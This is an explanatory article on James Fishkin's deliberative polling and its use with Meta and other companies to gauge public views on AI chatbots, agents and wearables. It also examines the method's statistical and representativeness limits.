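# James Fishkin on deliberative polling as public input into AI governance

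## Who is James Fishkin, and why does he think deliberating publics should help shape AI policy?

James S. Fishkin (born 1948) is an American political scientist at Stanford University. He invented the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a representative sample of the public, give participants balanced reading material, time for discussion and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again. Since 2022 his Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the method with technology companies, mainly Meta, and since 2023 most of the questions have been about AI.

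Fishkin came to AI policy from democratic theory. He holds doctorates in political science from Yale and in philosophy from Cambridge, according to *James S. Fishkin*, his biography from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). He proposed the deliberative poll in 1988, and by his own count he and his collaborators have run about 160. His books include *When the People Speak* (2009) and *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?* (2025). He told The Creative Process, an interview series, that the ills in the second title are partisan deadlock, voting out of party loyalty, and manipulation that makes the will of the people impossible to read. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama interviewed him about that book and the role of AI in a 2025 podcast episode, *Jim Fishkin on Deliberation and Democracy*.

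### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin uses "deliberation" in a narrow sense. In a 2025 interview, Salon's *Deliberative democracy*, he defined it as weighing the trade-offs between competing reasons for collective action. A deliberative poll brings together a cross-section of the public to do this for a weekend and measures any change in their opinions.

A deliberative poll starts with a random sample, or as close to one as the organizers can get. For America in One Room, a 2019 poll on five national issues, the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago drew participants from its standing panel by stratified sampling, sampling separately within groups so that each appears in the right proportion. Organizers use random sampling to avoid self-selection, because a meeting open to anyone fills up with people who already care about the subject.

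Everyone answers a first survey before receiving an invitation, and Fishkin told Salon that recruiters do not name the issue in advance. Some people will still decline to give up a weekend, but the first survey should show whether their opinions differ from those of the people who come.

Participants then get briefing materials with background on the issue and arguments for and against each proposal. Fishkin asks an advisory committee whose members disagree with one another whether the text is balanced and accurate, not whether they agree with it, according to Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* (2026), an account of a public conversation with him. Balanced materials guard against organizers steering the result, and sometimes against participants' partisan reflexes. Larry Diamond, who led America in One Room with Fishkin, said that its 55-page briefing deliberately avoided the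 words Democrat, Republican, Trump and Obama.

Participants talk in groups of about ten, each with a moderator who keeps the discussion civil and draws out quiet members. Online, the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform moderates with software that limits each speaking turn to 45 seconds. The mix of people matters as much as the moderation. Fishkin thinks that just presenting someone with a contrary argument may backfire, while hearing it from a fellow citizen in a moderated discussion gets the person to consider it.

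Each group also agrees on questions for a plenary session, where experts with competing views answer them. The experts give no speeches, so they cannot set the agenda, and because they disagree, no single authority can settle the matter. Small groups and plenaries alternate, and each session lasts about an hour and a half.

At the end, participants fill in the original questionnaire again in private. Because nobody raises a hand or signs a verdict, they have one less reason to go along with their group. Fishkin calls the opinion a participant holds at this point a considered judgment, even if it hasn't changed. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) stress in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, a report Fishkin co-wrote, that a view participants still hold after hearing the counter-arguments is also a finding.

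A control group answers both surveys but does not deliberate. Its answers help researchers account for any change in opinion unrelated to the event, such as a reaction to a news story that week. If support for a proposal rises ten points among participants and three points in the control group, researchers attribute seven points to the event, a calculation called a difference in differences. This measures the effect of the weekend as a whole but can't show whether good arguments or a slanted briefing changed people's minds, so it matters a great deal how well the committee vets the briefing text.

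### Why Fishkin settles for a sample

In *When the People Speak*, Fishkin argues that an institution that secures two of three democratic principles will usually lose the third. He calls this conflict the trilemma of democratic reform. The principles are political equality, which means that everyone's view counts the same; mass participation, which means that most of the population takes part; and deliberation, which means that those who take part weigh the arguments.

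A national election lets millions of people vote and counts their votes equally, but someone with one vote among millions has little reason to study the issues. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. Open meetings can produce serious discussion on a large scale, but the people willing to put in the hours will not resemble those who stay away. A random sample that deliberates preserves both deliberation and equality, since everyone has the same chance of selection, but most of the population never gets to take part.

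Fishkin accepts that loss partly on statistical grounds. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a few hundred people can represent a large country. He is also fond of a precedent from ancient Athens. *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (Fishkin, 2019), an essay expanding on his 2018 book of the same name, describes how Athens reformed itself after its war with Sparta so that the Assembly could no longer make law alone. A randomly selected body of citizens, the *nomothetai*, first had to spend a day hearing the case for and against.

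Fishkin regards a deliberating sample as second best to having the whole electorate deliberate. In 2004, he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national paid holiday for that purpose.

Fishkin calls the step from the sample to the population "the hypothetical inference": the sample's conclusions are those the population would reach if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. He gives criteria for judging whether a poll supports this inference. The sample has to be large enough and has to match the population in attitudes as well as demographics. Organizers should also check whether participants engaged with arguments on both sides, whether they learned anything, whether their opinions changed, whether the discussion stayed free of distortions, and whether the reasons behind the final judgments can be identified.

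The philosopher Cristina Lafont has criticized how Fishkin uses this inference. She argues that if the sample changes its mind and the rest of the country does not, giving the sample power means asking everyone else to defer blindly to conclusions they may reject. Fishkin answers that a government has to decide somehow, and that the usual alternative is to follow a poll of people who have not thought about the matter. His example is Japan, which considered moving its pensions into private accounts. Support fell from about 70% to 35%, according to figures he gave Salon, once participants understood that they would carry the investment risk themselves. Anyone outside the room could understand that reason, so nobody had to follow blindly. This is a good argument against ordinary polls, but it does less to show that a person who has heard the reason and still disagrees should accept the outcome.

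Fishkin contrasts deliberative polling with conventional polls and citizens' assemblies. He says conventional polls collect impressions of sound bites and headlines, and that some respondents answer almost at random. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people meet over months and issue recommendations. The assembly he criticizes most is the French climate convention. Peace Magazine quotes him as saying that the organizers sent 350,000 text messages and ended up with 150 people who volunteered to spend six months thinking about climate. He could not believe that these volunteers were no more interested in climate than the average citizen.

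The details vary between Fishkin's accounts (he told Salon that there were 400,000 messages and a commitment of a year or more). The ratio is also less damning than it sounds, because the French set out to recruit 150 people. Fishkin's better point is that nobody surveyed the members' opinions at the start, so nobody can now say how typical they were. His own polls also lose people between invitation and event, but he can use a first survey to check how typical the remaining participants are.

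Fishkin also objects that a citizens' assembly has to agree on a text, much as a jury has to agree on a verdict. He thinks the pressure to agree distorts what people say they believe. Confidential questionnaires can still show a consensus without requiring participants to reach one. Larger samples also help, since 100 or 150 people is a small sample for measuring changes of opinion.

### The argument about AI

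Fishkin's case for bringing the public into AI decisions is scattered over press statements, reports and interviews. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Most people have not thought much about how AI should behave. Fishkin holds this about public policy in general, because of rational ignorance. For AI his lab states it outright: Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*, a 2025 announcement, describes "a significant gap" between the technology under development and the public's understanding of it.
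2. The choices involve trade-offs between things people value. The same announcement speaks of "difficult tradeoffs with no simple answers". Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) uses similar language about a forum on AI wearables, where the trade-off concerned sharing data. Chang and colleagues call the questions novel and see in them "the beginnings of a social contract" for dealing with chatbots.
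3. Expertise does not settle those trade-offs. Fishkin leaves this premise implicit. It is built into the method, in which experts answer questions and take no part in the final survey.
4. A representative sample, under good conditions, can weigh the trade-offs. Fishkin says so of the 2023 Meta forum on chatbots. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* he describes national samples that "grappled with the pros and cons of each proposal" and reached considered judgments.
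5. What the sample concludes is good evidence of what the whole public would conclude. This is the hypothetical inference again. He relies on it whenever he calls the participants' views "the public's".
6. The people whom AI affects have a claim to influence those who make the decisions, private companies included. For governments Fishkin says this openly. For companies he leaves it largely implicit.

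Fishkin's argument implies that companies and governments should let the results guide them. He comes closest to saying this in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, which reports on the Industry-Wide Forum, a deliberative poll that the lab convened with six companies in November 2025. The poll was about AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions on a user's behalf. Fishkin says in the report that involving the public in shaping how agents behave builds trust and helps to align the tools with "societal values". A month earlier, the lab had applied the same reasoning to legislation. Its report *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law. Fishkin told The Creative Process that he does not want such methods to replace elections, only to make elections and constitutional processes more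 thoughtful.

The third premise holds for some AI questions and not for others. Whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, and on what terms, is largely a question of how much privacy people will give up for convenience, and engineers have no special authority to answer it. But how often an agent will make a costly mistake with someone's bank account is a question of fact. A company can learn from a weekend's discussion how much risk people will accept, but somebody else has to estimate the risk. Many proposals raise both kinds of question, and participants' judgment of those proposals is only as good as the factual part of the briefing.

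The sixth premise is harder to defend. Fishkin's basic principle, he told the podcast Real Progressives, is that democracy must connect the will of the people with "what's actually done". A state owes its citizens that connection, but a company that sells to customers in dozens of countries has no electorate, and it can reply that anyone who dislikes the product can stop using it.

His colleagues have been more willing to fill the gap. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief by Adam Fefer, starts from the idea that people affected by a policy have a right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. Fefer adds that democratic input becomes more essential as AI companies grow more powerful, and warns that competition and profit may crowd out the concerns of ordinary people. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, makes a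 similar case in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), objecting that a small group often sets the rules for AI behavior behind closed doors.

Fishkin's own appeal to trust is different because it gives companies a self-interested reason to listen. The announcement of the Industry-Wide Forum also promised them better "product market fit". But a company that consults the public out of self-interest may stop when it no longer benefits. Siu evidently sees this problem, since she writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for deliberation. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, a sympathetic account of Fishkin's experiments, notes that participants do not vote at the end, because no political authority is waiting for their judgment.

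### Does discussion push people to extremes?

All of this assumes that discussion improves people's judgment, and group polarization is a well-known reason to doubt that. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written at length about this tendency for people who discuss a question to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. Researchers usually attribute it to two mechanisms. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people hear favor that side, and members who want the others' approval shift their views toward the group's. A related worry is that confident speakers will dominate the discussion, and Fishkin concedes that educated and advantaged members tend to dominate juries.

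Fishkin replies that these findings come from research on juries and jury-like groups, which have to reach a verdict. His participants do not, and they record their final opinions in private. That addresses the second mechanism, social pressure, better than the first, lopsided arguments, because a person free of social pressure may still have heard only one side. To counter lopsided arguments, the poll depends on the vetted briefing and the mix of people at each table.

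America in One Room is his main evidence that the combination works. In September 2019, 523 American voters spent four days in Grapevine, Texas, discussing immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment, while 844 people served as a control group. Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 proposals. They ended closer together on 22 of them, and the change was statistically significant on 19. The control group showed no such movement. Republican support for deporting undocumented immigrants fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government grant to every newborn, fell from 61% to 21%. Each party's supporters also felt warmer toward the other's afterward, by 13 or 14 points.

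These shifts are large and run opposite to what a simple reading of Sunstein would predict. But they are party averages across the whole event, while group polarization is a claim about what happens at each table. Two parties can converge overall even if some tables move toward the extremes. Fishkin, Robert Luskin and two other colleagues tested for this in a 2021 article on small groups in earlier deliberative polls. They found no routine tendency for groups to move toward the extremes or toward the views of the socially advantaged.

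A follow-up one year later is more ambiguous. The researchers reached 463 of the original participants, who were 15 percentage points more likely than the control group to support Joe Biden for president. Fishkin takes this as proof that deliberation has lasting effects and makes people vote on the issues. A skeptic could take it as a sign that something about the weekend favored one side, and comparing participants with the control group can't establish which reading is right.

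It is uncertain how far the reassurance applies to AI. The voters in Texas arrived in two opposed camps, so a randomly mixed table was likely to include both sides. People may not be divided into camps over chatbot memory or how an AI agent should behave. If all ten people at a table lean the same way, the opposing arguments have to come from the briefing and the experts. The confident speaker may also be whoever uses the tools every day. A 45-second limit restricts how long that person talks, but the other nine may still defer to them.

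## What did the 2023 Meta forum on AI chatbots ask, and what did it find?

Fishkin's work with Meta began with a deliberative poll on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that Meta was then building. His lab ran the poll in December 2022. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll*, and a control group of similar size answered the same surveys. The sample represented the world's social media users outside China, not whole populations.

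The hardest questions concerned members-only spaces, where people meet by consent and may expect privacy. Support for letting platform owners capture video there rose from 59% to 71%, though only 43% supported removing spaces with repeated bullying. The average rating of the video proposal rose much less, from 6.81 to 7.25 on a 0–10 scale. A modest shift in ratings can move many people past the midpoint, so a change can look larger in percentages than in averages.

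Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced the next poll, which was about AI, in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* in June 2023. He wanted feedback on the principles people would like the technology to follow. Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for the event, which took place on October 28 and 29. Participants in each country deliberated separately in their own language. Chang and colleagues, who reported the results in April 2024, treat the event as four independent polls.

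The agenda's 38 proposals covered what a chatbot may remember, how human it may seem, which sources it should use, whether it may offend people, and whether users may have romantic relationships with it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioral science to policy, wrote the educational materials. An observer from Democracy Technologies, a publication on digital participation, described a 50-page information pack and two sessions of about three hours, each ending with a panel of six experts. In one small group, the first speaker cited the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. That speaker saw no problem with such relationships as long as users were aware of the facts, but the next speaker found the whole idea creepy.

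The polling firm YouGov recruited everyone from its opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. It interviewed 16,344 people, and 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of these to deliberate and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. In the end, 1,545 people deliberated, nearly twice as many as the lab had planned for, and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

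### What participants thought

Participants gave these opinions in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The table shows the percentage who favored each statement before and after deliberating.

| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations, even without informing the user | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
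| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even without informing the user | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
| Chatbots should limit conversations to friendly companionship | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
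| Users who know the facts may use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| AI has a positive impact | 77.6 → 81.7 | 56.4 → 61.0 | 65.8 → 74.6 | 49.8 → 54.4 |

Opinion depended mostly on whether users were informed. By the end of the forum, 78% of American participants would let a chatbot draw on past conversations if users knew about it and could delete their history, but only 34% would allow it if users were not told. Opposition among Americans to doing this without telling users rose from 35.7% to 51.8%, partly because people who had first answered "don't know" formed an opinion.

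But participants moved toward less frequent disclosure when considering how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a bot. The share who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from 33.6% to 19% in the United States and from 21.6% to 6% in Spain. Support grew for occasional reminders and for a single notice at registration.

Participants' answers about romance were inconsistent. In Brazil, 63.7% agreed after deliberating that users may interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds", whether or not anyone has informed them. Only 37.7% agreed when the proposal required users to be aware of the facts and mentioned romantic relationships. The first proposal was more permissive but had more support in all four countries. Participants were probably reacting to the mention of romance, and a weekend of discussion did not remove that effect. The Behavioural Insights Team,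 which analyzed a sample of the discussions, reported that people in Spain and Brazil strongly opposed romantic relationships with chatbots. The surveys show no such national difference, since support for the proposal that mentioned romance ended at about 37% in all four countries.

Participants also came to think better of AI. Chang and colleagues publish the control group's changes only for the proposals, so it is unclear how much of this shift the event caused. Some of it may have come from using chatbots, since the share of participants who had tried ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys.

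The surveys included five factual questions, all of which participants could answer from the briefing materials. Across the four countries, the share of correct answers rose in 19 of 20 comparisons. The largest gains were on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, which 60.0% of Germans answered correctly at the end, up from 39.5%. But even at the end, fewer than half of the participants in each country could pick the accurate definition of how a chatbot works, and only 24.4% of Americans knew what kind of data large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train on. Many participants therefore judged the proposals with a poor understanding of the technology.

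### How much of the change came from deliberating?

One German result shows how much the control group matters. German participants' average rating of humanlike chatbots that do not inform the user fell by 0.69 points, which is highly significant in a simple before-and-after test. But the German control group's rating of the same proposal fell by 0.50 points. The difference in differences is therefore 0.19 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

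The control group may have been reacting to the news, or the first survey may have got them thinking, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning.

Brazilian participants, by contrast, lowered their rating of chatbots using past conversations without informing the user. Their rating fell by 1.06 points, while the control group's rose by 0.09. The difference between these two changes is -1.148 points, and a result that large would occur less than once in a thousand times if deliberating had no effect.

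Chang and colleagues report this calculation for 36 of the 38 proposals in each of the four countries, or 144 results in all. Thirty are significant at the 5% level: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, about seven would still be significant by chance. The report describes ordinary t-tests and mentions no correction for running so many. Thirty is far more than seven, so deliberation probably did change some opinions, but several of the 30 may be false positives. Ten results are also significant at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce one or two.

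Compared with the control group, participants in all four countries became less supportive of using past conversations without informing the user, and more supportive of using them when users know and can delete the conversations. Both effects are statistically significant everywhere except Germany. They are the forum's most solid findings about deliberation, because the four samples were separate and agreement between them is better evidence than any single test.

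The other 114 results showed no significant effect. Some of these may be real changes that the forum was too small to detect, since shifts of less than about half a point were often not significant. For the rest, Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions matter too. They add that some participants became more confident in their original views, but they publish no measure of confidence.

That reply is partly right, because it is useful to know that support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship held up under discussion. But where deliberation didn't change opinions, an ordinary survey would have produced about the same percentages for far less money, and the organizers could only have found that out by running the forum.

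The German results need extra care because difference in differences is most convincing when the two groups start out alike, and German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event. In the other countries, they differed on one to three proposals, roughly what chance would produce. Chang and colleagues consider the German gaps small (the largest was 1.1 points) and note that the two groups generally leaned the same way.

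Yet five of the eight significant German effects are on proposals where the two groups' ratings differed at the start, and in all five the gap then narrowed or reversed. The largest effect, 1.01 points, was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own national organizations. Participants started 0.70 points below the control group. Their rating rose by 0.48 while the control group's fell by 0.53. If chance had made one group's first answers unusually low and the other's unusually high, both would tend to drift back toward normal even without deliberation, which statisticians call regression to the mean. It may not explain the whole effect, but nothing in the report rules it out.

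Uneven dropout may be why the German groups differed in the first place. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Polarization* that the lab randomly assigns people to deliberate or serve as controls, which should make the two groups similar on average. But 81% of the German controls finished the second survey, while only 40% of the Germans invited to deliberate took part. Answering another questionnaire is much less work than deliberating for a weekend, so the people who deliberated were a more select group.

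### What later studies add

The average rating of a proposal can also stay the same when people change their minds, because supporters who become opponents can be offset by opponents who become supporters. Goyal and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2024 report, looked for such offsetting changes in the 2022 and 2023 data. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on whether, in each pair of respondents, the one who rated a proposal higher in the first survey also did so in the second. It equals 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if pairs are as likely to switch order as to keep it.

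In 2023 the median score was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, meaning that about 66% of participant pairs kept their order, compared with 69% of control pairs. Participants reshuffled more on 41 of 44 questions. Goyal and colleagues take this small but consistent difference as a sign of genuine reconsideration, although tired participants answering more carelessly would also lower the score.

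More surprisingly, people in the control group, who did not deliberate, still switched order in nearly a third of pairs. This supports Fishkin's view that first answers to unfamiliar questions are often loosely held. The lab would have to survey participants a third time some weeks later to show that considered judgments are any firmer, and Goyal and colleagues report no such survey.

The same paper has evidence on the worry that discussion drives people apart. In 2023, participants' opinions became less spread out on 40 of the 44 questions, and the typical narrowing was somewhat larger than in the control group. In the 2022 forum, opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions. Like the party averages from Texas, these figures do not show what happened at individual tables.

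Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), who had no part in the 2024 report, used its American results in *DeliberationBench*, along with those of other deliberative polls, as a standard for judging how AI models influence people's opinions. They recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss proposals from the polls, including 34 from the 2023 forum, with one of six AI models for an average of ten minutes. A control group chatted with the models about travel.

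Opinions on the forum's proposals tended to move in the same direction as they had among the forum's 393 American participants, while the travel group showed no such pattern. This is some reassurance that the forum's results were not a fluke of one weekend or one set of discussion groups. It is also a little awkward for deliberative polling, because a short chat with a machine had a partly similar effect. However, opinions grew further apart after the AI conversations, whereas the original polls had brought them closer together. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that poll results on AI may soon be out of date because the subject is changing so fast.

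### Do the results generalize?

Chang and colleagues say the results are "generalizable to the general population of each country" because YouGov weighted them. Weighting counts some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as age, gender and education. It cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as an unusual interest in technology.

Such differences are likely when so few people take part. Only 9.4% of those interviewed deliberated, partly because the organizers did not invite the people they had assigned to the control group. About a third of those interviewed were interested, and 39% of those invited came, so the organizers could have expected about 13% to take part if they had invited everyone who was interested.

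Earlier deliberative polls had losses on this scale too. In *The problems of deliberative polls representativeness*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia pointed out that close to 85% of people had declined to take part in some of them. He argued that if those who accept differ systematically from those who refuse, the claim to represent the public is doubtful.

Fishkin and Luskin use a good test for this in *Deliberative polling: Representativeness*. They compare the people who attend with those who answered the first survey but stayed away. The 2024 report makes a weaker comparison, between participants and a control group whose members had all said they were interested too. It leaves out the 10,868 people who were not interested, although the lab seems to have had their answers, since the report refers to an "initial pre-survey" of everyone YouGov interviewed.

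One likely difference between the participants and the general public is experience with chatbots. About 60% of participants had already used one, which seems high for the autumn of 2023. Chang and colleagues found that users and non-users mostly agreed. One exception was that American users were 20 to 30 percentage points more favorable than non-users to letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. If the American sample had too many users, it overstated the country's support for that proposal. This problem affects the comparisons between participants and controls less, because both groups came from the same pool of interested people.

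The sample also falls short of the standard Fishkin set in earlier work. His first deliberative poll, in Manchester in 1994, used a national probability sample of 301 people, according to *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell). In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. *Deliberative polling: the basics* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007) defines the method as a survey of "a scientific, random sample". For America in One Room, NORC recruited by drawing home addresses at random, according to *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026). Fishkin's article *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* endorses cheaper online events, but still with stratified random samples.

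Only people who had joined a YouGov panel could be selected for the 2023 forum. Matching panel members to the population by age or education makes the sample representative on those characteristics. During a Europe-wide deliberative poll, Luskin told openDemocracy that a similar technique, filling quotas, introduces a bias because pollsters have to choose which characteristics count.

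## What have the later AI polls found, and can the method be scaled up?

In October 2024 Meta and Fishkin's lab held another AI poll, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The subject had changed from chatbots to AI agents. Participants discussed how much an agent should do unprompted to personalize a user's experience, and how agents and users should interact. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that 887 people deliberated and another 1,033 served as controls. Chang and colleagues, who reported the results in April 2025, again treat each country as a separate deliberation.

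The agenda contained 19 proposals. Participants preferred that users actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than having it remember by default or ask only once, according to Stanford CDDRL. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything and to be open about the tasks they complete. They were more willing to let an agent help with a user's relationships if the other person knew about it. After deliberating, fewer participants thought that proactive agents are intrusive, and fewer thought that AI will make people less lonely.

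*Comparing African Voices on AI*, a conference abstract by Tsoi about what seems to be the same event, gives percentages for two of the countries. After deliberating, 82.8% of Nigerian participants and 58.1% of South Africans approved of agents remembering past behavior by default. Nigerian approval was 90.9%, only eight points higher, when users could choose what the agent remembers. Among Nigerians, 92.9% also supported teaching users in real time about data use, and 88.5% supported agents that respond to emotional cues if the user is informed. When approval is this high for nearly everything, some of it may come from a habit of agreeing with survey statements, in which case the gaps between proposals are more informative than the levels.

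It is also unclear whom the participants represent. CDDRL calls them representative samples of each country's general population, while Meta describes the forum as feedback from "Meta's users". Meta's description seems more accurate, because large majorities had used AI before the event and everyone had to be able to join a video discussion, which rules out many people in Nigeria and India. The samples also averaged fewer than 200 people per country, so even a perfect random sample would have had a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

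### Agents and glasses in 2025

The Industry-Wide Forum returned to AI agents in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in the effort. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the risky uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed the user's approval before finalizing an action. In both countries, they favored culturally tailored agents over standardized ones and wanted agents to ask users about their norms instead of guessing from location or language.

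The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced these findings without percentages or comparisons with a control group. They describe participants' views after deliberating, and are not evidence that deliberating changed anyone's mind. The finding about approval is probably the most useful to designers, but it is hard to apply, because an agent that asks before every payment saves its user little effort, and one that rarely asks will sometimes make a mistake that nobody catches. People who say in a survey that they want a veto may also click "approve" without reading when they use the product.

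In the same announcement, Siu said that more companies would join a forum later in 2026. The forum had apparently not taken place by the middle of that year, when *Understanding AI Adoption*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page about a July symposium, listed only the 2025 event. A seminar notice from Stanford FSI, the lab's parent institute, mentions a recently completed "2026" forum but links to the 2025 results.

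Also in November 2025, Meta and the lab asked 550 people in the same two countries about AI wearables, chiefly glasses that can record what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reported in June 2026 that the share of American participants who wanted the glasses to capture only what the user specifically directs rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. For public places, 67.9% of the Americans wanted people to decide for themselves, while the Indian participants leaned slightly toward government rules.

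Opposition to glasses that decide on their own what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support fell only from 18.2% to 16.0%, so most of the increase came from people who had answered "don't know" or placed themselves in the middle. This fits Fishkin's belief that many people have no settled opinion until somebody gives them a reason to form one. However, the American report compares participants with the control group only before the event, so it gives no difference-in-differences estimate of how much of the change came from deliberating.

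### Do participants come to like AI?

Since 2023, the lab has published figures for ten national samples on whether people think AI has a positive impact on their lives. In all ten, more people thought so after deliberating than before. The table shows the six samples from 2024 and 2025.

| Sample | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2024 | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| Turkey, 2024 | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 75.5% | 83.9% |
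| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

The Americans in the 2025 wearables forum were less favorable to AI at the end than the Americans in the 2023 forum were at the start (49.8%). Unless the samples differed in some other way, two years of news and experience lowered opinion of AI by more than the 2025 forum raised it.

A study by Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and three colleagues in *AI & Society* is better evidence that deliberating raises support. They asked participants about using AI to help reallocate refugees, run a welfare-to-work program and decide on parole. According to the abstract at Stanford CDDRL, people who learned about these cases became more supportive overall of using AI in the decisions. The comparison group also deliberated, but on a different topic, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in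 Online Deliberation*, an account of the Stanford platform by team members Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026). Both groups had therefore been willing to give up time for a discussion, which removes a difference that weakened the German comparison in 2023.

Arnesen and colleagues present the result as experimental support for a link between knowledge and approval. But the experiment measured the effect of the whole event, of which knowledge was only one part. The rise also isn't automatic, since with the same format opinion moved by about one point in South Africa and by 8 to 12 points in the other four countries.

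### How the platform runs a discussion

These polls took place on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which has no moderator figure at all. A room usually holds 8 to 15 people for about an hour. Gelauff and colleagues describe how the software manages it:

1. Participants get technical instructions and introduce themselves in an icebreaker round.
2. The software takes the group through an agenda of three to six items, usually proposals. It introduces each with audio or video and displays arguments that the organizers vetted beforehand. Participants can vote anonymously, but only on procedure.
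3. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue that the whole room can see. One person speaks at a time, within the 45-second limit, although others may briefly interrupt. The developers also considered a weighted queue, which shared out speaking time slightly more equally, but early tests showed a preference for one that people could follow.
4. Quiet participants get a private prompt to speak. It can suggest a vetted argument that the group has barely discussed.
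5. Software flags abusive language, participants can report one another, and a human supervisor handles cases that need judgment.
6. Near the end, the group drafts the questions it wants to put to the experts.

A human moderator can't easily prompt a shy person in private, and calling on them in front of the group may embarrass them.

The software does not correct false statements. Fishkin's human moderators are also told not to, since a moderator who corrects people may seem to take sides. But a mistaken account of how a chatbot works can then go unchallenged unless the briefing or another participant contradicts it. In the American wearables forum, the share of participants who knew what kind of data large language models use barely rose, from 12.0% to 13.4%.

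Gelauff and colleagues report two randomized trials comparing the platform with other formats. In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, meet by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or use the Stanford platform without one. The topics were drug policy and the taxation of fuel and motoring, and opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. The platform recorded 266 Finnish participants. In Nepal, a trial on agricultural policy used an audio-only version with 268 participants. The Finnish findings mostly held there, despite more technical difficulties.

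This is good evidence that people don't need a human moderator to change their minds. It is weaker evidence that the discussions are as good without one, since two groups can shift by the same amount for different reasons, and a few hundred people are too few to detect small differences between formats. Participants are mostly satisfied. In the American wearables forum, more than 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part. But 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, which is a lot for software that its designers meant to be neutral.

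### What language models add

Language models have so far been used for supporting tasks. In a large event, dozens of groups write questions for the experts at once. A method by De and colleagues clusters similar questions into "superquestions" within minutes, so that the panel can cover what most groups wanted to know. Models have also been used in research. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024), Gelauff and others used a model to rate individual contributions from the transcripts. They call the ratings somewhat noisy, but nobody has to read every page to produce them.

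Models also help participants prepare. The wearables forum offered a chatbot that answered questions only from the briefing materials, and 56.5% of the American participants used it. A chatbot may help people who won't read a long document, but it also weakens the safeguard that Fishkin relies on most, because an advisory committee can vet the briefing materials but not every answer the chatbot will give.

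Meta's AI staff are working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on further uses, such as summarizing the themes of discussions as they happen, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

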